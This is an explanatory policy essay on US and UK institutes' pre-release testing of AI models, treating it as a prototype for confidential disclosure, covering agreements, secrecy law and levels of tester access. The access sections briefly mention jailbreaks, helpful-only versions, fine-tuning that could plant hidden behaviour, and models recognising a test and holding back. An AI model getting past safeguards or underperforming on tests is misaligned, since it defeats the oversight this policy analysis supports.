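# Government pre-deployment testing of AI models as a prototype for confidential disclosure

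## What the testing agreements are and what problem they might help to solve

On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a small unit of the American standards agency NIST (the National Institute of Standards and Technology), announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers of large AI models. Both companies would give the institute access to their major new models before and after public release. Each signed its own memorandum of understanding, a statement of intended cooperation that is not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* (2024), the two sides would also study together how to measure a model's capabilities and risks, and the institute would work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements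 to the companies.

Under a testing agreement, a developer gives a government body access to a model before releasing it. A finding is anything the testers learn about what the model can do, how it behaves, or where its safeguards are weak. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help. The public sees only a small part of the findings.

### Why governments want access and companies want secrecy

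A government that waits for a model's release learns what the model can do at the same time as everyone else, including criminals. Early access gives it time to ask the developer for a fix or to warn the people who will have to defend against a new capability. It also gives officials evidence beyond the developer's own claims. According to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), the British institute tested publicly available models in April 2024 and found that even basic "jailbreaks" (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards) worked on them.

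Government testers can often see more than a customer sees. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026), which announced new US agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, says that developers frequently supply versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. A customer who asks for help with a chemical weapon should get a refusal, which shows that the safeguard worked that time but not what the model knows. With the safeguards off, a tester can measure what an attacker would gain by getting past them. The announcement also says that officials want to understand the state of international AI competition, which is a less protective motive.

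An unreleased model is a trade secret. Competitors could learn from its test scores how far the company has got, and details of its training might help them catch up. Some of the secrets are also dangerous. A working method for defeating a model's safeguards helps the developer repair them, but it is just as useful to an attacker until they are repaired. An attacker could do even more harm with a copy of the model that has no safeguards.

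Companies nonetheless had reasons to sign. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Jackson that the institute's expertise would help the company find and reduce risks before wide deployment. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, spoke of American leadership and hoped the work would offer "a framework that the rest of the world can build on".

Testers also have secrets to keep, because a government needs test questions that no model has seen. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, developed a chemistry test called DualChem with the US institute. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026) that models learn widely distributed tests and "overfit" to them, meaning that they do well on those questions without having the general skill.

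### The two institutes

Britain started first. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, 11 countries and the leading companies agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations. The British government set up its AI Safety Institute at about the same time. In the institute's report, its chair recalled that the responsible ministry had employed a single AI researcher in June 2023. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical staff and had tested one frontier model (a model among the most capable of its time) before its deployment. The institute was renamed the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Several entries in the table below come from its dated list of announcements.

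The American body grew out of President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (2026) dates its creation to 2023, while Jackson dates its formal start to February 2024. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The center's daily work changed less than the rhetoric did. According to Tom's Hardware, it went on testing frontier models for cyber, biological and chemical risks.

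The US institute took a third name in autumn 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The name probably comes from President Trump's order that federal agencies say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes the order's effects at the space agency. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* (2026), last updated on 30 September, already uses the new name and confirms that companies take part voluntarily. Since the names keep changing, "the US institute" and "the UK institute" are easier to follow.

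The US institute has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). The US institute had no permanent director at the time, and two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the institute's staff to report informally to a White House office. The Associated Press also wrote that the institute had stopped publishing its research. That seems too broad, because the institute still issues guidance. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), it asked for public comment on a draft about measuring "uplift", the help a model gives a person beyond what that person already knows. Congress had asked a narrower question in August, about the missing reports on how safely particular systems performed.

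In August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing the hacking capabilities of advanced models, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). In September Anthropic did not give the UK institute Claude Mythos 5.1 to test before release, and the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their next models from the institute until American authorities had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). A month later a British minister announced that the institute was testing the latest models again, as reported in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (2026).

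| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Countries and companies at Bletchley Park agree to collaborate on safety evaluations | AI Security Institute |
| 5 February 2024 | UK institute reports that it has begun testing models before release | AI Security Institute |
| 2 April 2024 | UK and US institutes announce a partnership to test models jointly | AI Security Institute |
| 29 August 2024 | US institute announces agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | NIST |
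| 19 November 2024 | Both institutes announce their joint test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | AI Security Institute |
| 18 December 2024 | Both institutes announce their joint test of OpenAI's o1 | AI Security Institute |
| 14 February 2025 | UK institute becomes the AI Security Institute | AI Security Institute |
| June 2025 | US institute becomes CAISI | Tom's Hardware |
| May 2026 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI sign new agreements with the US institute | NIST |
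| August 2026 | White House completes a voluntary framework for testing hacking capabilities | Stanciuc |
| 1 September 2026 | Anthropic releases Claude Mythos 5.1 without a prior UK test | ITPro |
| September 2026 | White House reportedly asks OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK institute | ITPro |
| By 30 September 2026 | US institute takes the name CAISSI | NIST |
| October 2026 | British minister says the UK institute is testing the latest models | The Indian Express |
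| 24 November 2026 | US institute publishes draft guidance on measuring uplift | NIST |

### The disclosure problem

Suppose several states agree to limit AI development, for instance by banning the training of models above a certain size. They would probably want some research to continue, because a halt that also stopped safety work would leave them no better prepared when it ended. Exempt safety research is the work the agreement would still allow because its purpose is safety, defence or evaluation.

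The exemption creates an obvious way to cheat, because a laboratory could continue banned work and call it safety research. An outsider would struggle to tell the difference, since both kinds of work use large models, many chips and engineers trying to get the best performance out of a system. Even honest safety research can look like capability research. The UK's AI Security Institute wanted to know what AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) might do for a criminal, so it made its own agents as strong as it could. By May 2024, the institute reported, they ranked among the top three teams on GAIA, a public benchmark for AI assistants. An inspector would find it hard to distinguish this work from the same work done by a team with less trustworthy motives.

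So the other parties to the agreement would need to see what the exempt researchers were doing. The easiest way to show them is to publish the research, which is how scientists normally let others check their work. But some of this research is an information hazard, meaning that spreading it creates a risk even though it is true. For example, anyone who reads a full explanation of how researchers removed a model's safeguards also learns how to remove them.

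Publishing results while withholding methods helps only partly, because the details most useful for checking the exemption are often the most dangerous to publish. DualChem, the chemistry test, consists of 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale AI ran about 30 models on it and told FedScoop that models answered about half the questions correctly, that the best scored about 67%, and that models usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dangerous. These broad results are informative and seem fairly safe to publish, but they would be of little use to an inspector checking whether a laboratory had trained a model to do better at dangerous chemistry and described the training as evaluation. The inspector would need to see the training data, the instructions and the successive versions of the model.

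Confidential disclosure is one proposed solution. The researchers give the information to a named recipient, who may pass it on only under agreed rules. The recipient checks whether the work fits the exemption and tells the other parties the result without revealing the method.

Confidential disclosure removes some of the difficulty but creates new risks, because the recipient might leak the material, use it, or lack the skill to judge it. Parties who see only the verdict also have to trust whoever gave it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a proposal for strengthening Executive Order 14409 (the American order on models with strong cyber capabilities), objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". A similar objection applies to secret inspections, since other governments would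 have to take the results largely on faith.

Technical methods may reduce how much the recipient has to see. In March 2026 the US institute began working with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Not all safety research needs to be confidential. The UK institute gives away Inspect, the software it uses to run its tests, and the US institute's draft on uplift is open for public comment. Somebody has to decide which research does need confidential disclosure. If the researchers decide alone, a dishonest one can withhold everything by claiming it is too dangerous to show.

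### What "prototype" means

The testing agreements are a prototype for confidential disclosure in the limited sense that developers already use them to show a government things that they keep from the public and from each other. According to NIST, the US institute had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Tom's Hardware counted all five major American developers among the participants. This record is evidence against the claim that AI companies would never let officials see their secrets.

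But nobody designed the agreements to verify a treaty, and the US institute would be an odd choice of treaty inspector. Its duties, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

The participants are also volunteers, which limits what their good behaviour can prove. A company that signs a testing agreement expects to gain from it and can withdraw if it does not. A laboratory that was breaking a treaty would have a strong incentive to hand over a harmless model and hide the other one. Government testers mostly examine a model that its developer has chosen to present, usually one it plans to release, whereas an inspector of exempt research would also have to ask about experiments that nobody meant to release. So far, the recipient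 has been the company's own government or a close ally, but a treaty worth having would probably include rivals.

How far the existing procedure can stretch depends on its details. Five questions bring them out at each step, from the signing of an agreement to the response to a bad result:

- Who must disclose? Under the present agreements companies take part by choice; an exemption from a treaty would need a duty.
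- What must they disclose? It could be the model alone, or also the training records, the methods and the failures.
- To whom? The recipient might be one government, several governments or an international body.
- Who may pass it on, and to whom? A finding that the first recipient cannot share is no help to other parties, but each new recipient is another possible leak.
- What follows? A finding may lead to a repair, a delay, a penalty or nothing at all.

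## Writing the agreement and protecting company secrets

The memoranda that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024 are not public. A NIST spokesperson declined to share them at the time, citing "commercial sensitivities", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024). No text seems to have emerged since, even through freedom-of-information requests. The public therefore knows only what the signatories announced, and any account of the detailed terms is inference.

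### The American agreements

NIST's announcement mentioned little beyond access, joint research and feedback. According to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*, the two companies were among sixteen that had already made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration, but the new agreements went further by letting officials review the models themselves.

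NIST wrote that each memorandum "establishes the framework" for access, which suggests that the memoranda set general terms and the two sides settled the details for each model separately. Those details matter to a company, which would want to know whether the institute receives a copy of the model or only a connection to it, who may see the results, how long the institute keeps the material, and who pays if it leaks. NIST's *Model Agreements*, an archived list of the agency's standard forms, includes a nondisclosure agreement for receiving proprietary information. NIST could have signed one alongside each memorandum, but there is no public evidence that it did.

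In May 2026, when the US institute announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, it said it had also renegotiated its older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. The new versions reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a spokesperson said the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI "reflect updated MOUs", so those two are apparently still memoranda of understanding. NIST calls the three new ones "agreements", and its announcement does not explain their legal form. The announcement was gone from the Commerce Department's website within a week, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026).

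A company that signs with the institute is also opening its model to other agencies. According to NIST's announcement, evaluators from across the government may take part in the tests, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national-security experts from several agencies. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, which should protect the model better against outsiders but probably makes the findings harder to publish.

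Anthropic had particular reason to care which officials could see its material. Tom's Hardware reported that the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk in March 2026 because it refused to loosen its models' limits on autonomous weapons, and that two lawsuits were still open when the renegotiated agreement became public. The institute had no permanent legal standing then, because Congress had not passed any of the bills that would have provided it. The staff's informal reporting to the White House, which PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) also covered, shows that a company can agree terms with a small technical body and later find that the body answers to somebody else.

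### The British agreements

Britain began with less paperwork. The companies' promise at Bletchley Park to cooperate on testing was voluntary and gave the UK institute no power to demand a model, but it was enough for testing to begin. According to FedScoop, the institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024, about eight months before the British government and Anthropic signed a published memorandum.

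That February 2025 memorandum mostly concerns the use of AI in public services and the economy. When it signed, Anthropic said it would continue to work with the UK institute to evaluate capabilities and security risks. OpenAI's July 2025 memorandum is similarly broad, covering public services and data centre investment. On security, it provides for a new programme under which OpenAI and the institute share technical information.

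In December 2025, Google DeepMind went further. Alongside a general memorandum with the government, it announced a research partnership with the UK institute that includes joint publications and shared access to its proprietary models, data and ideas. Their planned research included monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. This partnership is closer to disclosing safety research than ordinary pre-release testing is, because the company is offering to share research material as well as a finished product.

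All three memoranda are statements of intent, not contracts, so they are unlikely to contain the rules for handling a particular unreleased model, such as who may hold the passwords or when the testers must delete their copies. The institute and the companies presumably put such rules in separate confidentiality agreements. If so, the public in Britain, as in the United States, can read that the parties agreed to cooperate but cannot read the terms.

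### American law on secrets in government hands

Much of a company's protection comes from the general law, which applies whatever the memorandum says. The Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. 1905) makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's trade secrets and certain other business information without legal authority. An employee who breaks this law faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and also loses the job.

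The Act applies only to federal employees and a few other groups, so it does not generally reach an outside contractor or a foreign official. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court ruled that a company cannot sue to enforce the Act, although it can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release its information.

A company that wants money after a leak needs another route. One is the Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows some claims against the government for wrongs committed by its employees. In 2005 a federal appeals court let Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals pursue such a claim after the Food and Drug Administration posted what the company said were its trade secrets on a public website. Another route is the constitutional rule that the government must pay for property it takes. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a trade secret can count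 as property, and that the government may owe compensation if it discloses one after explicitly guaranteeing confidentiality. The guarantee in that case came from a statute, and it is much less clear whether a promise in a non-binding memorandum would be enough.

The Freedom of Information Act, by contrast, requires federal agencies to release their records to anyone who asks, unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information obtained from outside the government. The leading case, *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), arose when a South Dakota newspaper asked how much each grocery store took in food stamps. The Supreme Court ruled that information is confidential at least where its owner normally keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. A memorandum therefore has some legal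 weight even if nobody can enforce it, since it can serve as evidence of that promise.

Exemption 4 protects what a developer tells the testers better than what the testers find out themselves. The statute requires that information be "obtained from a person", and a score from the institute's own test does not obviously qualify. In 2010 a federal appeals court ruled that the Federal Reserve could not use the exemption to withhold details of its emergency loans from Bloomberg, because the central bank had generated those details itself. A developer could answer that test scores reveal the properties of its secret product. That argument seems fairly strong before the model's release and rather weak afterwards.

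Congress has closed this gap for one kind of contract, the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), which a federal laboratory can sign with a company under 15 U.S.C. 3710a. The laboratory may not disclose confidential business information it receives from the company. It may also withhold results of the joint research, ordinarily for up to five years, if they would have been confidential business information had they come from the company. So a test score that might be open to the public under a memorandum could stay secret under a CRADA.

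The Freedom of Information Act has a gap for information that is dangerous to release but isn't a business secret. Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified in the interest of national defence or foreign policy. Agencies used to withhold other sensitive material under Exemption 2, until the Supreme Court ruled in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011) that this exemption covers only personnel matters. The Navy had used it to withhold maps showing how far the damage from an explosion at one of its bases would reach. Officials could likewise be unable to withhold an unclassified method for defeating a model's safeguards, which gives them a reason to classify more than they otherwise would.

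Congress can also pass a statute that exempts certain information from disclosure, which agencies can then withhold under Exemption 3. This protection is firmer than a promise of confidentiality, but it is not always permanent. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, for example, protects companies that share information about digital threats with the government. The administration relied on the act's liability protections for GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that it launched in July 2026. As Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) pointed out, those protections were due to expire on 30 September unless Congress renewed them.

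### A testing contract that anyone can read

NIST publishes templates for some of its contracts. They show the terms the agency usually offers, though the 2024 memoranda may differ from them in important ways. NIST's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2018) is its standard two-party CRADA. It takes effect when all the parties have signed, and an attached research plan describes the work. NIST used a multi-party version to enrol members in its AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of companies, universities and others that helped the institute develop its methods.

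NIST's *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement* contains more detailed terms. ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) is a research programme in which companies submit chatbots for NIST to study. Its test scenarios are harmless, such as planning meals or discussing television without giving away the plot. NIST signs the agreement under its general powers and its AI powers, not under the CRADA statute.

Under the contract, the model stays on the developer's servers, and NIST receives only connecting software and login credentials. NIST may use these only for the research project and share them only as the contract allows. It must delete them within 60 days of the project's end, but may keep one copy to prove that it followed the rules. The chatbot's answers are not secret. NIST may publish them in anonymised form with its scores and analysis, and may share them with other companies in the programme.

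Several other clauses would be worth copying. NIST remains responsible for its obligations when it hands work to a contractor, which partly makes up for the Trade Secrets Act's limited reach. The confidentiality terms preserve whistleblowers' rights to speak to Congress or report a danger to public health to an inspector general. The Federal Tort Claims Act and related laws determine what the government owes if something goes wrong. Either side can leave on 30 days' notice, but a departing company cannot take back the answers its chatbot has already given.

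This last clause addresses the worry that a developer who dislikes the early results will withdraw to keep them from being published. But NIST can ask for such broad publication rights partly because the stakes are low. The contract states that ARIA is exploratory research and not a test for oversight or certification. A developer has less to fear from publication when it lends NIST a meal planner than when it lends an unreleased model with the safeguards off.

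### British law on secrets in government hands

Britain has no general equivalent of the American Trade Secrets Act. If an official leaked a company's secret, the company would normally sue for breach of confidence. Under the classic test, from *Coco v A N Clark (Engineers) Ltd* (1969), the company must show that the information was confidential, that the recipient got it in circumstances that created a duty to keep it confidential, and that the recipient then used or disclosed it without permission. A court can order the recipient to stop and can award the company money.

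A duty of confidence can arise without a binding contract. An engineer at the UK institute who receives an unreleased model under an unenforceable memorandum would very likely owe the developer this duty, because anyone in that position would understand that the material was secret. The Official Secrets Act 1989 adds criminal penalties for certain damaging leaks about security, defence or international relations, but it would not normally cover a purely commercial secret.

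The UK institute belongs to a government department, so the Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to it. Four of the Act's exemptions matter most here:

- Section 41 covers information that the department obtained from someone else and could not release without committing an actionable breach of confidence. There is no separate weighing of the public interest, although a court considers the public interest when it decides whether a breach would be actionable.
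- Section 43 covers trade secrets and information whose release would be likely to harm somebody's commercial interests. The department must still release it unless the public interest in secrecy is greater.
- Section 24 covers information that needs protection for the sake of national security, again subject to the public interest.
- Section 23 covers information that comes from or relates to the intelligence agencies, including GCHQ, the signals-intelligence agency. The public interest does not come into it.

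Section 41 has the same weakness as the American Exemption 4, since a finding the institute made itself is not information it obtained from the developer. Section 43 partly makes up for this because it covers information whose release would do commercial harm, whoever produced it. British officials can also withhold dangerous material more easily than American officials can, because section 24 requires them only to show that national security calls for withholding a document, not to have classified it.

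### A memorandum, a contract and a statute compared

The testing agreements are voluntary, but most of the secrecy rules come from statutes. A government could also require disclosure by statute, as the European Union has done. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

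| | Memorandum | Research contract | Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | The signatories, as a matter of good faith | The signatories; under the ARIA template NIST also answers for work it delegates to contractors | Everyone the law covers, including companies that never agreed |
| Remedy for a leak | None from the memorandum itself, though the general law still applies | A claim against the government, within the limits of laws such as the Federal Tort Claims Act | Whatever the statute provides, such as prosecution of the official |
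| Remedy if a company withholds information | The government can complain or end the cooperation | The government can end the contract or possibly sue, but only over what the company promised to hand over | Fines or court orders |
| Ease of exit | Easy, unless separate terms apply | Fairly easy; 30 days' notice under the ARIA template | Hard; the company must leave the market or get the law changed |

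Companies have shown that they prefer federal agreements to state legislation. In the same week that NIST announced the first two memoranda, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill with penalties for violations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the federal agreement and wrote that it was important for this to happen at the national level, which Jackson read as a criticism of the bill. California's governor later vetoed the bill.

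The companies' preference for voluntary disclosure is defensible, because a developer that trusts the testers may tell them about problems that legislators did not anticipate, while a developer under compulsion tends to hand over what its lawyers say it must. The British record partly supports this, since the UK institute got unreleased models without any power to demand them. But the argument depends on the developer wanting the testers to succeed, which a laboratory hiding banned work would not. Each country would therefore need a statute requiring disclosure of exempt research. The detailed handling rules could still come from a contract like ARIA's, whose terms on deletion, contractors and whistleblowers do not depend on the company having volunteered.

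### A journalist asks for a test report

Suppose the US institute has tested an unreleased model and written a report with four parts: the developer's description of the model's design, the model's scores, a working method for defeating its safeguards, and advice to other officials. A journalist files a freedom-of-information request for the whole report.

The institute cannot refuse a request merely because it promised the developer secrecy, since an agency's contract cannot override a statute. It has 20 working days to respond. Under a presidential order of 1987, it should normally warn the developer before releasing anything the developer might consider confidential, and the developer will probably object.

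The institute can easily withhold the design description under FOIA Exemption 4, and an official who released it anyway could go to prison under the Trade Secrets Act. It can also withhold the advice fairly easily, because Exemption 5 protects internal deliberation before a decision. The scores are harder to protect. If the institute ran the tests under a CRADA, it can probably withhold the scores for five years. If it ran them under a memorandum alone, it has to argue that its own scores would reveal the developer's secrets. The method for defeating the safeguards is safe from release if it is classified. Otherwise, the institute must rely on a broad reading of Exemption 4 to cover a weakness that its own staff discovered.

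The institute then has to go through the report again and release whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt material. The journalist might get the headings, the dates and a description of the general method. If that seems too little, the journalist can appeal within the agency and then go to court. A judge would usually expect a list describing each withheld record and the reason for withholding it. Lawyers call this list a Vaughn index, after a 1973 case.

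In Britain the deadline is also 20 working days. Section 41 would protect the design description. The scores would fall under section 43, and the department would have to weigh the developer's commercial interests against the public's interest in knowing whether the model is dangerous. The case for disclosing the scores may be stronger once the model is on sale. Section 24 would probably protect the method for defeating the safeguards, and section 23 would protect it outright if GCHQ had contributed it. Separate exemptions for policy-making and free discussion among officials might cover the advice. A dissatisfied journalist can complain to the Information Commissioner, an independent regulator, and then appeal to a tribunal, which costs much less than an American lawsuit.

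A recent American requester fared worse than this example might suggest. On 7 August 2026 the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked four federal agencies for the White House's framework for testing models under Executive Order 14409, the names of the participating companies, and the legal authority for the framework. These are different records from the memoranda, but the same law applies. The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources, according to a court declaration from Protect Democracy (2026). The group sued on 1 September, arguing in its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) that the value of the records "is measured in weeks" because new models were already going through the secret review.

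The White House science office soon produced 132 pages. Gary Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, reported that officials had blacked out nearly everything of substance. On 30 October, the government refused to release any part of another 30 records, totaling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal, which came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

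The government withheld the seven-page framework under Exemptions 1, 3 and 5, but not Exemption 4, according to Bot Mutiny's report on the Vaughn index. Exemption 3 can protect a company's information if another statute does, but the combination suggests that officials were mainly guarding the government's own secrets. By contrast, in the first testing agreements the government promised to keep the companies' information confidential.

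Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, predicted something like this in June, objecting that the order left no way to obtain the testing criteria or results through freedom-of-information requests. That slightly overstates the law, since anyone can file a request and a judge can overrule a refusal. But the order classifies the benchmark, and American judges usually defer to the executive on classification. Even a requester who wins may receive the report on a model long after its developer has replaced it.

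## Giving testers access to an unreleased model

Once both sides have signed an agreement, the developer has to decide how much access to give testers. Testers can learn more if they can retrain the model or read its internal workings than if they can only type questions into it, but deeper access also exposes more to theft.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) tries to map this trade-off for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. The project consulted 39 experts, some from the leading AI companies, and was supported by Google. It used three levels of access that other researchers had proposed: black-box, grey-box and white-box. The framework covers private testers and not government regulators, but it still seems to fit the two institutes fairly well, because officials and private testers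 need much the same things from a model.

### What each kind of access reveals

With black-box access, the tester sends the model questions and reads its answers, much as a customer does. This can be enough to prove that a danger exists, because one useful answer about making a weapon shows that the model can give one, though a refusal is much weaker evidence that it can't. Hurel and colleagues also cite Stephen Casper and others, who argue that testers limited to questions can mistake the causes of a model's behaviour because they know little about its design.

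Black-box access also carries the risk of distillation, in which a competitor collects enough of a model's answers to train an imitation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled OpenAI's models. But DeepSeek would have needed only the service OpenAI sells to the public, so giving a few government testers access adds little to this risk, except that they see the model earlier.

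The UK institute (AISI) wants considerably more access. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of its first year, AISI asked for both the version of each model that the developer plans to release and a "helpful-only" version, which follows instructions but has not been trained to refuse harmful ones. It also wants to switch the filters around the model on and off.

A tester can compare the two versions to decide how to spend the remaining time. If the helpful-only version can plan a serious cyberattack but the release version refuses, the public's safety depends on the safeguards, so the tester should attack those. If neither version can plan the attack, a jailbreak matters less.

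The institute also asks to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples the tester chooses. This gives some idea of what a determined attacker could get out of a stolen copy. Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model the riskiest kind of access, because someone could use it to remove protections or plant hidden behaviour. A developer can reduce this risk by giving testers a separate copy, so that their changes never reach customers, but someone still has to guard that copy.

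Besides access to the model, the UK institute asks for the developer's own test results, a description of the planned safeguards, and regular conversations with the engineers who know the model best. If the developer's staff scored much higher on a similar test than the government's testers did, the testers have probably not found the best way to use the model. The documents would also give an attacker a list of known weaknesses.

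Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Hurel and colleagues put the full text of these steps at the grey-box level of access, above the final answers that any user sees. The text can help a tester work out whether a model failed because it lacked the knowledge, refused, or recognised a test and held back. The written steps do not always match the process that produced the answer, so they are imperfect evidence. Developers have a commercial reason to hide the full reasoning, because it is good material for distillation.

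White-box access includes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A white-box tester can also study the training data and the model's internal activity, and may find a planted behaviour that no question has triggered. Hurel and colleagues think this level of access probably gives the most accurate picture of a model's risks. But nobody can recall weights after a leak. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the complete model soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. The UK institute's list of what it needs for a good test does not include the weights.

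Hurel and colleagues rated how much each kind of access would contribute to particular harms. A "high" rating means the access is a main route to the harm and an attack would be much harder without it. They based the ratings on published research, reported incidents and expert opinion, and call them indicative. A dash in the table means they gave no rating.

| Kind of access | Theft of the model | Copying the developer's methods | Tampering with the model | Getting past safeguards | Accidental exposure |
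|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

A treaty that asked only for paperwork would still carry a risk of accidental exposure. A folder of test results is easy to mislay, and the last column shows that Hurel and colleagues give it the same rating for accidental exposure as the weights.

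A rule that demands "enough" access would leave most of these choices open. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to giving outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", but according to Hurel and colleagues, there is still no consensus on what sufficient access means. An agreement on exempt research would need to specify which versions of the model and which documents testers receive, and whether they also receive the model's full reasoning and its weights.

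### Choosing where to test

In the simplest arrangement, the developer keeps the model on its own servers and lets testers connect to it. The weights never leave those servers, and the developer can cut the connection at any time. But the developer may be able to record the testers' questions and train the next model to answer them, which is why AISI wants guarantees against logging. The testers also have to trust that they are connected to the model the developer described, which a treaty inspector could not take for granted.

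If the model moves to government servers, the testers can keep their questions private and make sure that nobody alters the model between tests. The government then has to guard the weights. The UK institute says its precautions for commercially sensitive work include dividing staff into groups with different access, keeping a list of names for each group, and using code names for the main companies and each pre-release test. It also pays for regular attempts to break into its own systems.

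Hurel and colleagues suggest secure hardware enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer where a tester could work with the weights but not take them away. They also recommend logins that expire automatically. Otherwise, an intruder could use a forgotten account long after the test has ended.

The American agreements permit testing in classified facilities. Besides being secure, these facilities let testers use highly sensitive information about attackers and their methods, which AISI says is often needed for detailed work on how an AI system could cause harm. For example, if an intelligence agency knows where a particular group's attempt to make a weapon failed, cleared testers can find out whether the model would have solved that problem. The drawback for an international arrangement is that foreign inspectors would rarely be allowed inside.

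### How much time testers get

The UK institute has described three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and a report. If these find something worrying, staff spend one to two weeks testing the model by hand, trying to draw out its abilities and defeat its safeguards. The deepest tests, which can include trials of how much the model helps real people, take several weeks. The institute called these tiers a work in progress. To save time, it designs its tests and drafts the outline of its report before it receives the model.

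Suppose a developer hands over a model 14 days before release. Running the automated tests and writing the report could take the whole period. If an alarming result appears on day 10, only four days remain for the testers to check whether it is real and then for the developer to fix the model.

There are few figures for how many days testers had with particular models, but two recent cases of limited testing came up in Parliament on 8 July 2026. In the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Charlie Maynard, a committee member, said that the institute had produced only interim results on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a compressed testing window. He added that it had been unable to verify how well the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked. Kanishka Narayan, then the AI minister, disputed that the institute had been unable to evaluate the models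 and offered to send the committee more detail. Both could be right, because testers can complete many tests and still run out of time to check the exact version that customers will use.

A test that is short or uses little computing power can reveal a danger but can do little to rule one out. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) summarised a briefing in which the institute said that estimates of a model's hacking ability depend on how much computing power the testers use. A report of a reassuring result should therefore state how many days the test lasted and how much computing power it used.

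If the version to be released arrives late, testers can start early on a "proxy", a version that resembles it. The UK institute was considering doing most of its testing this way. But the results carry over only if the two versions are similar enough, and the institute called the definition of "similar" an open scientific question. Safeguards are probably the hardest part to test on a proxy, because a developer can keep adjusting the filters after training ends.

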